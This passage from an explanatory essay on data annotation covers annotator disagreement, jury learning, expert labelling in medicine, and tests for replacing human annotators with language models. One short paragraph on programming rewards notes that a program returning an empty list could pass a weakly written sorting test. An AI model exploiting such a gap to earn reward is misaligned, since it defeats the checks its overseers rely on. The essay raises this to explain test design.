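A distribution also doesn't record who disagreed. The figure 0.4 could come from two groups with firmly opposed views or from a single group in which everyone is unsure. And if the site removes only comments that score above 0.5, the model will make the same decision about this comment as one trained on majority votes.

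The second method is to predict each annotator's label separately. The model receives a comment and a code for one annotator, and learns from that person's past labels how they tend to judge. The developer can then estimate how each annotator would label a new comment. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which such models were better than ordinary ones even at predicting a single combined label. Most crowdworkers label only a few items, though, so the model has to infer their missing labels from people who resemble them.

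Jury learning, the method that Gordon and colleagues propose, builds on these individual predictions and adds a decision about whose views should count. They trained their system on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. It works as follows:

1. The system learns to predict individual ratings. It combines a language model's representation of the comment with representations of the annotator and of the groups the annotator belongs to, much as a film service predicts what a particular viewer will like.
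2. The developer fills the seats of a jury, usually twelve. A seat can specify one characteristic, such as "woman", or several together.
3. For each new comment, the system randomly draws many juries that fit the description and predicts every juror's rating.
4. It averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median across juries as the verdict.
5. It reports how often other juries with the same composition would have decided differently. It can also find the smallest change in composition that would reverse the verdict.

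If the manager gives ten seats to group A and two to group B, an average of 4.6 jurors will find the invented comment abusive. With six seats each, the average is 6.6, a narrow majority. She can also vary the jury by subject, for example by reserving four seats for women when a comment is about women's rights.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to put together juries. These had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the juries implied by the original dataset, and using them changed 14% of the system's classifications. The choice of jurors therefore has practical consequences, but judging whether the new decisions were better would require an agreed standard for what the communities should remove.

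The system's predictions were far from exact, missing an individual juror's rating by an average of 0.62 points on the five-point scale, but a standard model missed by 1.05. Like other simulated annotators, the system also supplies ratings for people who have never seen the comment and so cannot explain or reconsider them.

The method also gives the developer a lot of power. Gordon and colleagues say it would bring progress if a well-intentioned actor used it. A less scrupulous company could fill the jury with people who are rarely offended, then advertise that a diverse panel had approved its decisions. Choosing jurors is better than inheriting them from an old dataset only if someone outside the company can see and challenge the choice.

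### A comment stays up or comes down

The most practical objection is that a product has to act. The site cannot remove 40% of a comment.

A site that has to make one decision about each comment can still keep every annotator's answer in the dataset. It can then choose its decision rule later and change it without paying for new labels. It might hide a comment when most annotators from the targeted group find it abusive, or send divided cases to a human moderator. Majority voting is another such rule, and it treats wrongly removing a comment and wrongly leaving it up as equally bad. A support forum for abuse survivors and a forum for political debate would probably weigh those errors differently.

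For many products, prescriptive annotation is still the sensible choice. Users of a large site need to know what they may post, and a written rule is easier to understand and appeal against than the predicted votes of twelve people. The site could first use descriptive labels to find out where its members disagree, then write the rule and have annotators apply it consistently.

### Why practitioners avoid diversity

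Kapania, Taylor and Wang (2023) interviewed 16 people who work on AI and surveyed 44 for *A hunt for the Snark*. These practitioners had a nuanced understanding of annotator diversity but rarely designed their projects to allow for it. The sample is too small to show how common this is in the industry, but the reasons the practitioners gave are informative.

The main practical obstacle was that practitioners could not see how annotators were hired. A team that can't tell who is in the pool can't know whether group B is represented. There were also conceptual obstacles, since it was hard to say how a dataset should account for workers' different backgrounds. Kapania and colleagues trace the resistance to an ideal of neutral, objective data. Practitioners who hold that ideal tend to treat differences between annotators as bias they should correct, so they see a more diverse pool as a source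 of worse data.

Collecting many labels per comment is also expensive. Collecting 104 labels for each of the 20,000 comments in the abuse project would take about 2.1 million labels, 35 times as many as the manager planned. She could save money by asking a larger and more varied group only about comments on which the first three annotators disagree. But there is a 22% chance that all three would call the invented comment "not abusive", and then group B would never see it.

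## What domain experts add

The fourth premise of the human-centred argument is that some judgements need domain knowledge, and ImageNet's mislabelled ferrets are enough to show this. It is harder to say which judgements need it, and whether the experts a requester finds will agree with one another.

### Four kinds of expertise

People can know a field in different ways. *Formal training* teaches a pathologist the accepted criteria for a disease. *Practical experience* teaches a fraud investigator which odd-looking claims are usually innocent. *Lived experience* is personal knowledge gained through direct involvement in everyday events, a dictionary definition used in *Towards Experience-Centered AI* (Gautam, Chandra and colleagues, 2025). Someone who has had depression may notice that a chatbot's cheerful reply would have felt dismissive. The paper reports that researchers in health and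 design now widely treat such knowledge as expertise, though critics say it lacks scientific rigour. One person's experience may be unusual, so it is better evidence that a problem exists than of how common the problem is.

*Skill in annotation* is separate from all of these. A skilled annotator applies a rule the same way to the thousandth item as to the first, and notices when the guidelines don't cover a case. Experts don't automatically have this skill. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which clinical annotators looked for pneumonia in chest X-ray reports. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.085, barely better than chance, and the researchers concluded that medical training alone was not enough for high agreement.

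### Who counts as an expert in research papers

Machine-learning researchers often don't say which kind of expert they used. Díaz and Smith (2023), in *(Re)Defining Expertise in Machine Learning Development*, reviewed 96 papers that involved domain experts in building a system, and 38 gave no explicit criteria for choosing them. In a larger review, *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), the same researchers found no explicit criteria in 51 of 112 papers. For 29 papers, they could not infer a definition from the context either. One paper described three graduate students and an undergraduate as experts in biology. These students may have been suitable for testing the software, but readers who assume the experts were professors will misjudge the result.

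When Díaz and Smith could identify a basis for expertise, it was usually a profession, a qualification or time spent in a job. Researchers rarely looked for other kinds of knowledge. The sample is not representative because the search covered only paper titles, but researchers who mention experts in their titles ought to be more careful about the term than most.

In the larger review, experts took part in data collection 44 times and in formulating the problem 4 times. Only 18 papers involved experts in more than one phase of development. Díaz and Smith object that limiting experts' roles in this way treats an expert as a store of facts and wastes her other abilities. A cardiologist's time is expensive and she may have no special insight into algorithms, but this justifies limiting her role only if the developers have already chosen the right problem and the right records, which she may be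 better placed to judge.

### Eleven consultants, sixty patient records

Sylolypavan and colleagues studied labels from 11 consultants (senior hospital doctors) in a Glasgow intensive-care unit. The consultants had independently rated the same 60 patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each record contained six values, including heart rate, blood pressure and the doses of two drugs. One consultant put 22 of the 60 records in the middle category, C, while another put 2 there.

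The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's labels, then ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a different intensive-care dataset. Half came from patients who left intensive care alive within the hour, and half from patients who died there within the hour. The kappa between pairs of models' ratings averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. A hospital could therefore end up with a very different system depending on which of these consultants it hired to label its data.

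A majority vote did not help much. A model trained on the majority label of all 11 consultants scored 0.254 on the new patients, where 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.438 when the researchers counted only the votes of consultants whose labels a model could learn to reproduce well. They recommend checking this "learnability" before combining experts' labels. However, a consultant who rated every patient C would also pass the check, because it measures consistency.

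Another common remedy is to let the most senior expert decide. Sylolypavan and colleagues doubt that such a "super expert" always exists, but they could not test this directly because the consultants were anonymous. Instead, they checked whether the models that best reproduced their own consultant's labels also did best on the new patients. The correlation was 0.51, which provides little evidence about seniority.

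The study probably exaggerates how much models would differ in practice. With only 60 training records, a few different labels can change a model considerably. The scoring was also harsh, because a model was right only if it gave an A to a patient about to leave or an E to a patient about to die. The consultants had rated how ill patients were, not what would happen to them in the next hour.

The most useful thing the researchers learned from intensive-care staff was that consultants usually consider how a patient's readings have changed over the previous five to ten hours. They learned this after the first tests. Each of the 60 records covered a single hour, so the consultants had judged patients without information they would normally use, which may explain some of their disagreement. The researchers added a second test with five hours of readings per patient, but the consultants' original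 labels were still based on the single-hour records. An expert who helps define the problem can point out such a gap before labelling starts.

### What retina specialists found by talking

Discussion can resolve some disagreements between experts. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues studied the grading of diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause vision loss. Doctors grade photographs of the back of the eye on a five-point scale from no disease to the most advanced form. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,958 photographs, then discussed the ones they disagreed about until they reached consensus.

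Each specialist working alone found between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases of moderate or worse disease identified by the consensus. A majority vote of the three found 88.1%, and the other 11.9% were found only through discussion. The true share of missed cases may be higher, because the specialists discussed only photographs on which their grades differed. They would not have caught a case to which all three gave the same wrong grade.

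Some of the disagreements had a right answer. Dust and marks on the lens can look like microaneurysms, the tiny bulges in blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease. The same marks recurred across many images, and the specialists learned to recognise them. Spotting misleading records like these takes some knowledge of the camera as well as the eye. The patrollers who knew that most poaching attacks were missing from the data had a similar advantage over the developers.

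The specialists also disagreed over whether an image with numerous haemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease. The official scale did not settle this, so they agreed on more precise definitions. Afterwards, all three said they had graded more precisely than doctors usually do in practice. The resulting labels are more reliable, but they do not quite match what a patient would be told at an ordinary appointment.

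Having three specialists discuss every training image would have been far too expensive, so Krause and colleagues trained their model on more than 1.6 million images with ordinary grades and used 3,737 images with consensus grades to choose its settings. The model agreed with the specialists' consensus about as well as individual ophthalmologists did. The researchers credit the small expert set with a substantial improvement, but they also enlarged the training set, raised the image resolution and changed the model's design, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the experts.

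### The cost of a mistake

A screening model gives each patient a probability of disease, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a patient is referred to a specialist. Suppose that p is the probability, F is the cost of referring a healthy patient and M is the cost of missing a sick one. Referring the patient has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × F < p × M, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

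If missing a case is 19 times as bad as a needless referral, the clinic should refer everyone whose probability of having the disease is above 5%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. An engineer can calculate the threshold, but choosing the ratio requires knowing how fast the disease progresses, how well treatment works if it starts later and how many extra patients the specialists can see. Patients also have a stake in this choice, and their experience of the disease is relevant to it.

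Krause and colleagues set their thresholds to catch almost every case. When the model's grade differed from the consensus by two or more steps, it was too severe 53 times and too mild 3 times. Erring toward severity is sensible for screening as long as a doctor reviews the positive results, though a test that counted all errors equally would make it look like a fault.

### Principled, iterative and improvised labels

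The retina specialists started with an established scale and revised its boundaries as they went. Other teams work differently. *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels* (Muller et al., 2021) distinguishes three patterns in a study of labelling teams that included domain experts. Broadly, a team can settle its labels in advance from accepted principles (principled design), revise them over several rounds (iterative design), or work them out as it goes along (improvisational design).

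Principled design makes sense where a profession already has a good classification, and it lets later users look up what the labels mean. It works badly if the classification has gaps that nobody notices until the labelling starts. Iterative design can fill the gaps, but labels from different rounds may then follow different rules. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts developing guidelines for an AI annotator set aside disputed cases until the guidelines were clearer, but they did not update labels they had already agreed on when the guidelines changed. The *PrionNER* annotators did go back and apply their later decisions to earlier abstracts, which is easier with a small set of 70 abstracts than with a large one.

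A team labelling something new may have to improvise. The main danger is that nobody records the decisions, so a later user can't tell whether two labels differ because the cases differ or because the experts changed their minds.

*Position* (2026) argues that all ground truth is a human construction. This is more convincing for the line between moderate and severe disease than for whether there is dust on the lens. The paper also advises experts and developers to establish a shared vocabulary and a common understanding of what they are labelling and why, which is advice that doesn't depend on the claim about ground truth.

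### Knowledge that doesn't fit in a label

Even a well-designed label records only the expert's conclusion. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, observed managers at a major US hospital as they evaluated five AI tools. All five had scored well against labels from qualified experts, but none met the managers' expectations in practice. Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish between experts' "know-what", the answers that the labels capture, and their "know-how", the practices they use to deal with uncertainty. A radiologist who is unsure about a shadow might compare it with last year's scan or call the doctor who ordered the new one, but a label of "benign" doesn't record those steps.

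Much know-how is tacit, like the knowledge that Forsythe's engineers missed. Asking experts for their reasons is one way to record more of it. Park and colleagues designed a tool, Ziva, that lets experts mark important concepts and choose from five types of justification for a label (*Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists*, 2021). This helps with reasons the expert can state, but is less likely to help with a radiologist's sense that a scan "looks wrong".

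A model can sometimes learn such a pattern from labelled scans, but only if it is visible in the scans. The model cannot learn what the radiologist learned from the telephone call, however many labels are added.

### Doctors who write the criteria

Experts can record more in a rubric than in a label because a rubric lets them specify what a good answer should contain. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests language models on 5,000 health conversations. The project drew on 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Introducing HealthBench*. Physicians wrote the rubric criteria, and the language model GPT-4.1 marks whether an answer meets each one.

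To check the marking, OpenAI also had physicians mark some answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks from 186 physicians. In each case, usually two physicians marked whether an answer met one criterion. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two people marking at random in that proportion would disagree on only about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore a little under 0.4.

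A few unusually strict or lenient physicians did not cause the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the marks of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The choice of criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method. Physicians were no more consistent when marking cases in their own specialty. This was a weak test, though, because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases he or she had marked.

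Missing information had a clearer effect. When a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, the odds of physicians disagreeing were 2.55 times as high as when there was no uncertainty. When medicine had no settled answer, the odds were essentially unchanged, perhaps because physicians can agree that a question is open and that a good answer should admit it. Giving physicians fuller cases should reduce disagreement slightly, but missing information explained only about 3% of the variation, and most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

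GPT-4.1's marks agreed with physicians' marks about as well as physicians agreed with one another. By April 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, answers from GPT-4.1 and another OpenAI model, o3, were also scoring higher on the test itself than physicians' answers.

A successor, HealthBench Professional, appeared in April 2026. It concentrates on the work of clinicians, and at least three physicians adjudicated every example, as OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) explains. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores from the launch:

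| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |

The physicians had unlimited time and access to the web. Their low score shows that doctors can know what a good answer contains and still leave some of it out when they write one. The score also narrows the fourth premise, because models can now outscore doctors by standards that doctors set. The case for needing doctors therefore rests more on setting those standards than on supplying the answers.

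### Professionals who compare finished work

For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI collected 1,320 tasks, such as producing a legal document or a slide deck, from 44 occupations and tested models on 220 of them. Professionals based the tasks on their own work. They needed at least four years of experience, with an average of 14, and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. A typical task takes an expert seven hours. Other experts reviewed each task about five times before it entered the dataset.

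For the main results, experts from the relevant occupation ranked two or more pieces of work instead of adding up points on a rubric. They were not told which pieces came from a model and which from a human professional. They could consider style, layout and relevance as well as accuracy, so ranking let them use standards that they might struggle to write down. The blinding was imperfect because some models' work had recognisable features, and Grok's occasionally included the name "Grok".

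Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader that OpenAI trained to imitate them agreed with them 66% of the time. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's own models had been improving steadily on the test, so that figure is not a reliable guide to current models.

Ranking uses a lot of expert time. Experts made nine comparisons per model on each of the 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, and a comparison took more than an hour on average. Testing one model therefore took about a year of full-time work, which experts would have to repeat for the next model, whereas they need to write a rubric only once.

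Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. They also put the full context into each request, whereas professionals often have to find out what a client wants. The results show how well models do the part of expert work that somebody has already managed to specify. They provide much less evidence about the know-how that Lebovitz and colleagues found missing from the hospital's tools.

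### When a crowd is good enough

Aroyo and Welty list the belief that experts are better annotators as one of their seven myths of annotation. A crowd can match an expert because majority voting makes a group more accurate than its members when most of them know the answer. If nine crowdworkers each label an item correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, which few experts could improve on. But voting makes a group less accurate than its members when most of them don't know the answer. If each worker labels a rare ferret correctly only 40% of the time, the majority will be right only about 27% of the time.

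Crowds should do well on tasks that rely on common knowledge, such as reading digits or telling ships from horses. They can also do well on tasks that look specialised but aren't. For *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024), a pathologist and a computer scientist each annotated the same 200 scientific abstracts. They agreed with a kappa of 0.788, although only the pathologist had medical training. The researchers used the computer scientist's labels to estimate the best that non-experts could do. Careful reading seems to have mattered more than medical knowledge for this task.

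Claims that crowds match experts also depend on who the experts were. Díaz and Smith mention a 2008 paper on non-expert annotation in which the "expert" labels came from existing gold-standard datasets, without information about who had made them. A crowd's agreement with such labels is hard to interpret, because the labels may not have been very good.

Experts make mistakes that a model trained on their labels can partly correct. *Event-Level Identification of Sleep Apnea Using FMCW Radar* describes a model trained on physicians' labels for interruptions in breathing during sleep. In some cases the model came closer to the true values than the physicians did. When a patient's breathing stopped often, the physicians tended to mark normal breaths as abnormal too, and the researchers suggest fatigue as one reason. A model trained on many recordings can average out such occasional lapses, but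 probably not a mistake that every physician makes.

Expertise can also be the wrong kind for the task. The AI researchers who rated web pages for Li and colleagues knew a great deal about language models, yet their ratings poorly predicted which filter would produce the best model. They did not know how a single page affects training, and no profession gives people practice at judging that, whereas intensive-care consultants can learn from whether their patients recover.

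A requester unsure whether a task needs experts can have one expert and several ordinary annotators label the same few hundred items. If the labels differ mainly because of random mistakes, more ordinary annotators will probably help. If the ordinary annotators keep making the same mistake, the requester needs the expert, at least to write the guidelines and check the difficult cases. Expert time is also more valuable where existing data is scarce. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a language model for law, tax and journalism, describes steering specialists towards subjects that the training data barely covered.

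## Whether AI can replace human annotators

The manager of the abuse project hired contractors to label her comments, but she could have given her guidelines to a language model instead. The fifth premise of the human-centred argument is that machines cannot fully supply the judgement this work needs. Whether that is true depends on what she wants from an annotator. If she wants each comment labelled correctly under her guidelines, the model only has to match the label a careful person would choose. If she wants to know what the site's members think, the model has to stand in for those members. Somebody also has to decide what counts as abuse, which raises the question of who has the authority to decide as well as who is able to.

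### Models against crowdworkers and careful readers

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) was an influential early comparison. Research assistants labelled 6,183 tweets and news articles for properties such as topic and stance, and ChatGPT and experienced crowdworkers worked from the same instructions. Measured against the assistants' labels, ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowdworkers. It cost less than $0.003 per label, about a thirtieth of the crowdworkers' price. At that rate, the manager could have had all 20,000 comments labelled once for about $60.

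ChatGPT was also consistent. Two runs at its default setting agreed on 91% of labels, while two research assistants agreed on 79%. But running one model twice is more like asking one person twice than asking two people. The comparison also couldn't have shown ChatGPT to be more accurate than the research assistants, because it treated their labels as the correct answers.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) evaluated language models as annotators without using a set of correct labels. They took labelling tasks from 14 published political science studies, such as deciding whether a speech treats climate change as a security threat, and drew 100 texts from each. All three, who were PhD students, and 13 language models independently labelled every text. They then used Krippendorff's alpha to compare agreement between models and humans with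 agreement among the humans.

On the seven tasks where people agreed more, their average agreement was 0.61, and every model but the oldest had an agreement with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, people's agreement was 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them was between 0.29 and 0.44. Crowdworkers, who labelled a subset of the texts, agreed with the PhD students less than the models did. The models disagreed with one another mainly about texts that had divided the people. When the researchers rewrote one vague set of guidelines, agreement among the three of them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models came close to that level.

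Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a model's disagreement with a person should not automatically count as the model's mistake, and that quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human coders. They suggest reporting a range when the guidelines still allow more than one reading of a text. For example, if 30 of 100 speeches clearly mention a threat and another 10 could be read either way, the reported share would be 30% to 40%.

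This is strong evidence against the fifth premise as a general claim about ability. But the human benchmark was modest. The three coders had no training for the tasks, no pilot and no discussion of difficult cases, and the researchers acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more.

Results on more specialised tasks vary. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a model marked evaluative language more accurately than linguists in training and about as well as a senior researcher, although neither people nor models agreed well enough to supply reliable training data. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) reports that the best model's agreement with people on story structure was 0.794, compared with 0.872 between people. The total time fell by about 65% when the model tagged the transcripts first and people then checked the tags.

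*LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) found that models could not generally replace human annotators, even on comments that people had found clear. *Universal NER v2* (2026) found that models also fell short of people at marking names in many languages, but the models were chosen partly for their low cost and the prompts were deliberately not refined. Better models could well close gaps like these, since the guidelines already define the right answer.

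### Principles, tests and proofs

Developers also use models in place of the people who compare chatbot answers. Anthropic described one such method, constitutional AI, in 2022. It trains a chatbot to be harmless roughly as follows:

1. The developers write a list of principles, for example that the chatbot should prefer the less harmful answer.
2. The chatbot answers a provocative request, criticises its own answer under one of the principles and rewrites it. The developers train it on the rewritten answers.
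3. The chatbot writes two answers to each of many further requests. An AI annotator reads a principle drawn from the list and picks the answer that fits it better.
4. The developers train a reward model on these picks instead of human choices, then use it to train the chatbot as usual.

Anthropic still used human comparisons to train for helpfulness. AI feedback can work about as well as human feedback, at least for some tasks. In a 2023 experiment on summarising, Harrison Lee and others at Google found that people preferred summaries from a model trained on AI feedback to those from a basic model 71% of the time. For a model trained on human feedback, the figure was 73%.

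People write a page or so of principles instead of making many thousands of choices, but those principles leave many cases undecided. A rule against harmful answers doesn't determine whether explaining how to pick a lock is harmful. The AI annotator decides such cases by its own interpretation, which the developers discover only if they check a sample of its choices.

Some answers can be checked without an annotator. To train a model on programming, developers can run each program it writes against a set of tests and reward the model if the program passes them all. People still have to write the tests and can get them wrong, as happened with HumanEval. If a test for a program that sorts numbers checks only that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it, a program that always returns an empty list would pass.

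Mathematical proofs allow a stricter check. Someone writes the theorem in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program verifies that every step of the proof follows from the axioms and the rules of logic. If the proof passes, the theorem is true as written, and no annotator has to read the proof. People may still need to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are declared as natural numbers, so a carelessly written theorem can be true but differ from the one the mathematician intended.

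Checking one statement is far less work than grading thousands of proofs, and better models can do much of that checking too. Tests and proofs therefore show that not every answer needs human judgement. They work because people have defined correctness in a form a computer can apply. Nobody has done that for abuse, except by crude methods such as listing swear words.

### A test for replacing annotators

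A requester who can't check answers automatically needs some other way to decide whether a model is good enough. A simple accuracy score won't settle it, because people don't fully agree with the majority label either. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the model with each human annotator in turn. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. If three moderators and a model had labelled the same 100 comments, the manager would proceed like this:

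1. She leaves out one moderator.
2. For each comment, she counts how many of the other two moderators agree with the model, and how many agree with the moderator she left out.
3. She works out the share of comments on which the model did at least as well as that moderator, and the share on which the moderator did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. She tests whether the model's share is significantly higher than the moderator's share minus a margin. The margin allows for the model being cheaper.
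5. She repeats this for the other two moderators, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half the moderators.

Suppose that, out of 100 comments, the model did at least as well as the moderator on 85, and the moderator did at least as well as the model on 90. The model is then 5 percentage points behind. It wins this comparison if the margin is 20 points but loses if the margin is 10, because 100 comments are too few to be confident that the true gap is under 10 points. Calderon and colleagues used 20 points for experts and 10 for crowdworkers because experts cost more to hire. The same results could therefore justify replacing an expert but not a crowdworker. That may make sense for a research budget, but a hospital might reasonably want a stricter margin for experts than for crowdworkers. The person choosing the margin has to judge how much quality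 to give up for a lower price.

The test was tried with six models on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets, but success varied within a single task. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on questions about colour, such as whether there was a bluish glow, but struggled with questions about shape, such as whether the lesion was asymmetrical. These models are now about two years old, so the variation between questions is more informative than the pass rates.

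The method requires the same people to label every item, which crowdworkers rarely do. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *AltRA-Test*. They draw many random samples of the items, take three human labels for each item and calculate the agreement. Then they swap one of the three labels for the model's and recalculate it. By default, the swap may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If people's agreement is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so agreement can fall no lower than 0.56. The model passes if about 95% of the samples meet this condition.

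Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, though not every model could handle every type. The models passed in 35% of the combinations of model and dataset (71 of 201), and in 47% with the best prompt for each combination. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets. Results varied widely by task. Every text model passed at judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where agreement among human annotators was 0.90.

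The pass mark seems to be set at about the right level. Omar and colleagues could check the verdicts for one set of photographs because they knew the true labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Passing the test still doesn't show that the labels are valid, since a model could pass by sharing the annotators' mistakes, such as the one about ferrets. The test is also unreliable when annotators hardly agree. In simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass once agreement among annotators fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against relying on the test when agreement is below 0.2.

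People also have to label the sample, but a small sample can support a large amount of automatic labelling. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) extracted details of how language-technology papers had used annotators. A team of 12 people annotated 41 papers and settled their disagreements, at an estimated cost of €6,300. The best model's agreement with the settled labels was 0.606, while the human annotators' agreement with one another had been 0.585. The model was then used on 1,603 other papers, which would have cost about €246,000 to annotate by hand at the same cost per paper.

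### Accurate labels and wrong conclusions

A model that labels most items correctly can still mislead a researcher if it makes more mistakes on one group than another. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated a study of 10,000 patients to test whether a new antibiotic causes more side effects than an older drug. The true effect was 1.0 on the scale used. An annotator read each patient's notes and recorded whether they mentioned a side effect.

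| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Makes mistakes at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects with the new drug and 1% with the old one | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects with the new drug and 30% with the old one | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate of the three annotators came closest to the truth about the new drug's safety. The other two had almost the same accuracy, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) likewise warns that even 95% accuracy does not prevent misleading results when a model's errors are related to what the researcher is studying.

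Yang and Wang found similar problems with real data. In a trial of a reading programme in American primary schools, trained people had scored the pupils' essays, and the estimated benefit was 0.44. When eight language models scored the essays instead, the estimate ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores gave only a modest estimate. In a study of Russian state television, annotations from some models reproduced the original finding that broadcasts credit officials with good economic news, while those from others suggested that they tend to blame officials for bad news.

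Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured this risk on a larger scale. They define "LLM hacking" as reaching a wrong scientific conclusion because of how the researcher set up the model, whether by accident or on purpose. They repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts. Using the resulting labels, they tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

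The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about half the time, compared with about 62% for choosing conclusions at random. The most common mistake was missing a real difference. Just by choosing among the models and prompts, a dishonest researcher could have produced a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, and could have reversed 68% of the real differences.

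These figures probably overstate the risk for a careful researcher today. The strongest models tested were of GPT-4o's generation. Error rates approached 70% for results close to the threshold of statistical significance, where even a second set of human labels might have changed the conclusion. However, Baumann and colleagues removed items on which the annotators disagreed, which made the models' task easier than usual.

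Better models should reduce the problem but may not remove it, because accuracy explained only 8% of the variation in risk. Careful wording of prompts explained less than 1%. Using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. But a sample of 100 misses many real effects. Corrections that combine the two kinds of label also reduce false positives, but they miss more real effects.

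### Spending expert time where models disagree

If models tend to disagree about the same texts that divide people, their disagreement can show where human attention is most useful. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* tested this in a mathematics tutoring project where two education experts were developing guidelines for labelling each thing a tutor says with one of 29 teaching moves, or with none. The experts met weekly to label transcripts and argue over cases, and wrote a first version of the guidelines by January 2026 and a final one by July.

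The researchers gave the January version to six models from six companies, which each labelled 6,595 remarks that the experts had never seen. They scored the disagreement over each remark from 0, when all six models chose the same label, to 1, when all six chose different ones. The formula is

D = −Σ p × log₂(p) / log₂(6)

where p is the share of models that chose a given label and the sum runs over all the labels chosen. If five models chose one label and the sixth another, D is about 0.25. An even split between two labels gives 0.39, and an even split among three gives 0.61.

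A language model then revised the January guidelines, using the disputed remarks and one of three kinds of help from the experts. In one version, the experts accepted, rejected or edited revisions the model had drafted. In another, they answered written questions about the boundaries between labels. In the third, they labelled 120 disputed remarks between them and gave a reason for each label, without seeing the models' labels. The six models then applied each set of guidelines to 4,032 remarks that the experts had labelled between January and July.

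| Guidelines | Expert time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First version (January) | | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts checked the model's revisions | 0.9 hours each | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| Experts answered questions | 3.0 hours each | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed remarks and gave reasons | 2.8 hours each | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version (July) | About 300 hours each on the whole project | 57.8% |

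The ranges cover different ways of using the experts' input. Asking experts for labels and reasons worked best, and the improvement was largest for the labels the models had disagreed about most. Having experts check the model's drafts, which is an obvious way to keep a human involved, brought almost no improvement.

The study does not show that three hours of expert work can replace 300. The experts gave this help after finishing the six months of work, so they already knew the material thoroughly and had decided where many of the boundaries lay. They had also produced the labels used to score the guidelines. The study covered one project and two experts, and even the best guidelines led to a wrong label about a third of the time.

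The comparison with the model working alone is more telling, because accuracy did not improve even though the model rewrote the entries for all 29 moves using the same disputed remarks. The researchers suggest that a model can detect that two labels overlap without being able to predict which side of the boundary the experts would choose. A better model might predict that choice more often, but where the experts have not yet decided, there is no choice to predict, and somebody has to make the decision.

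### Standing in for people

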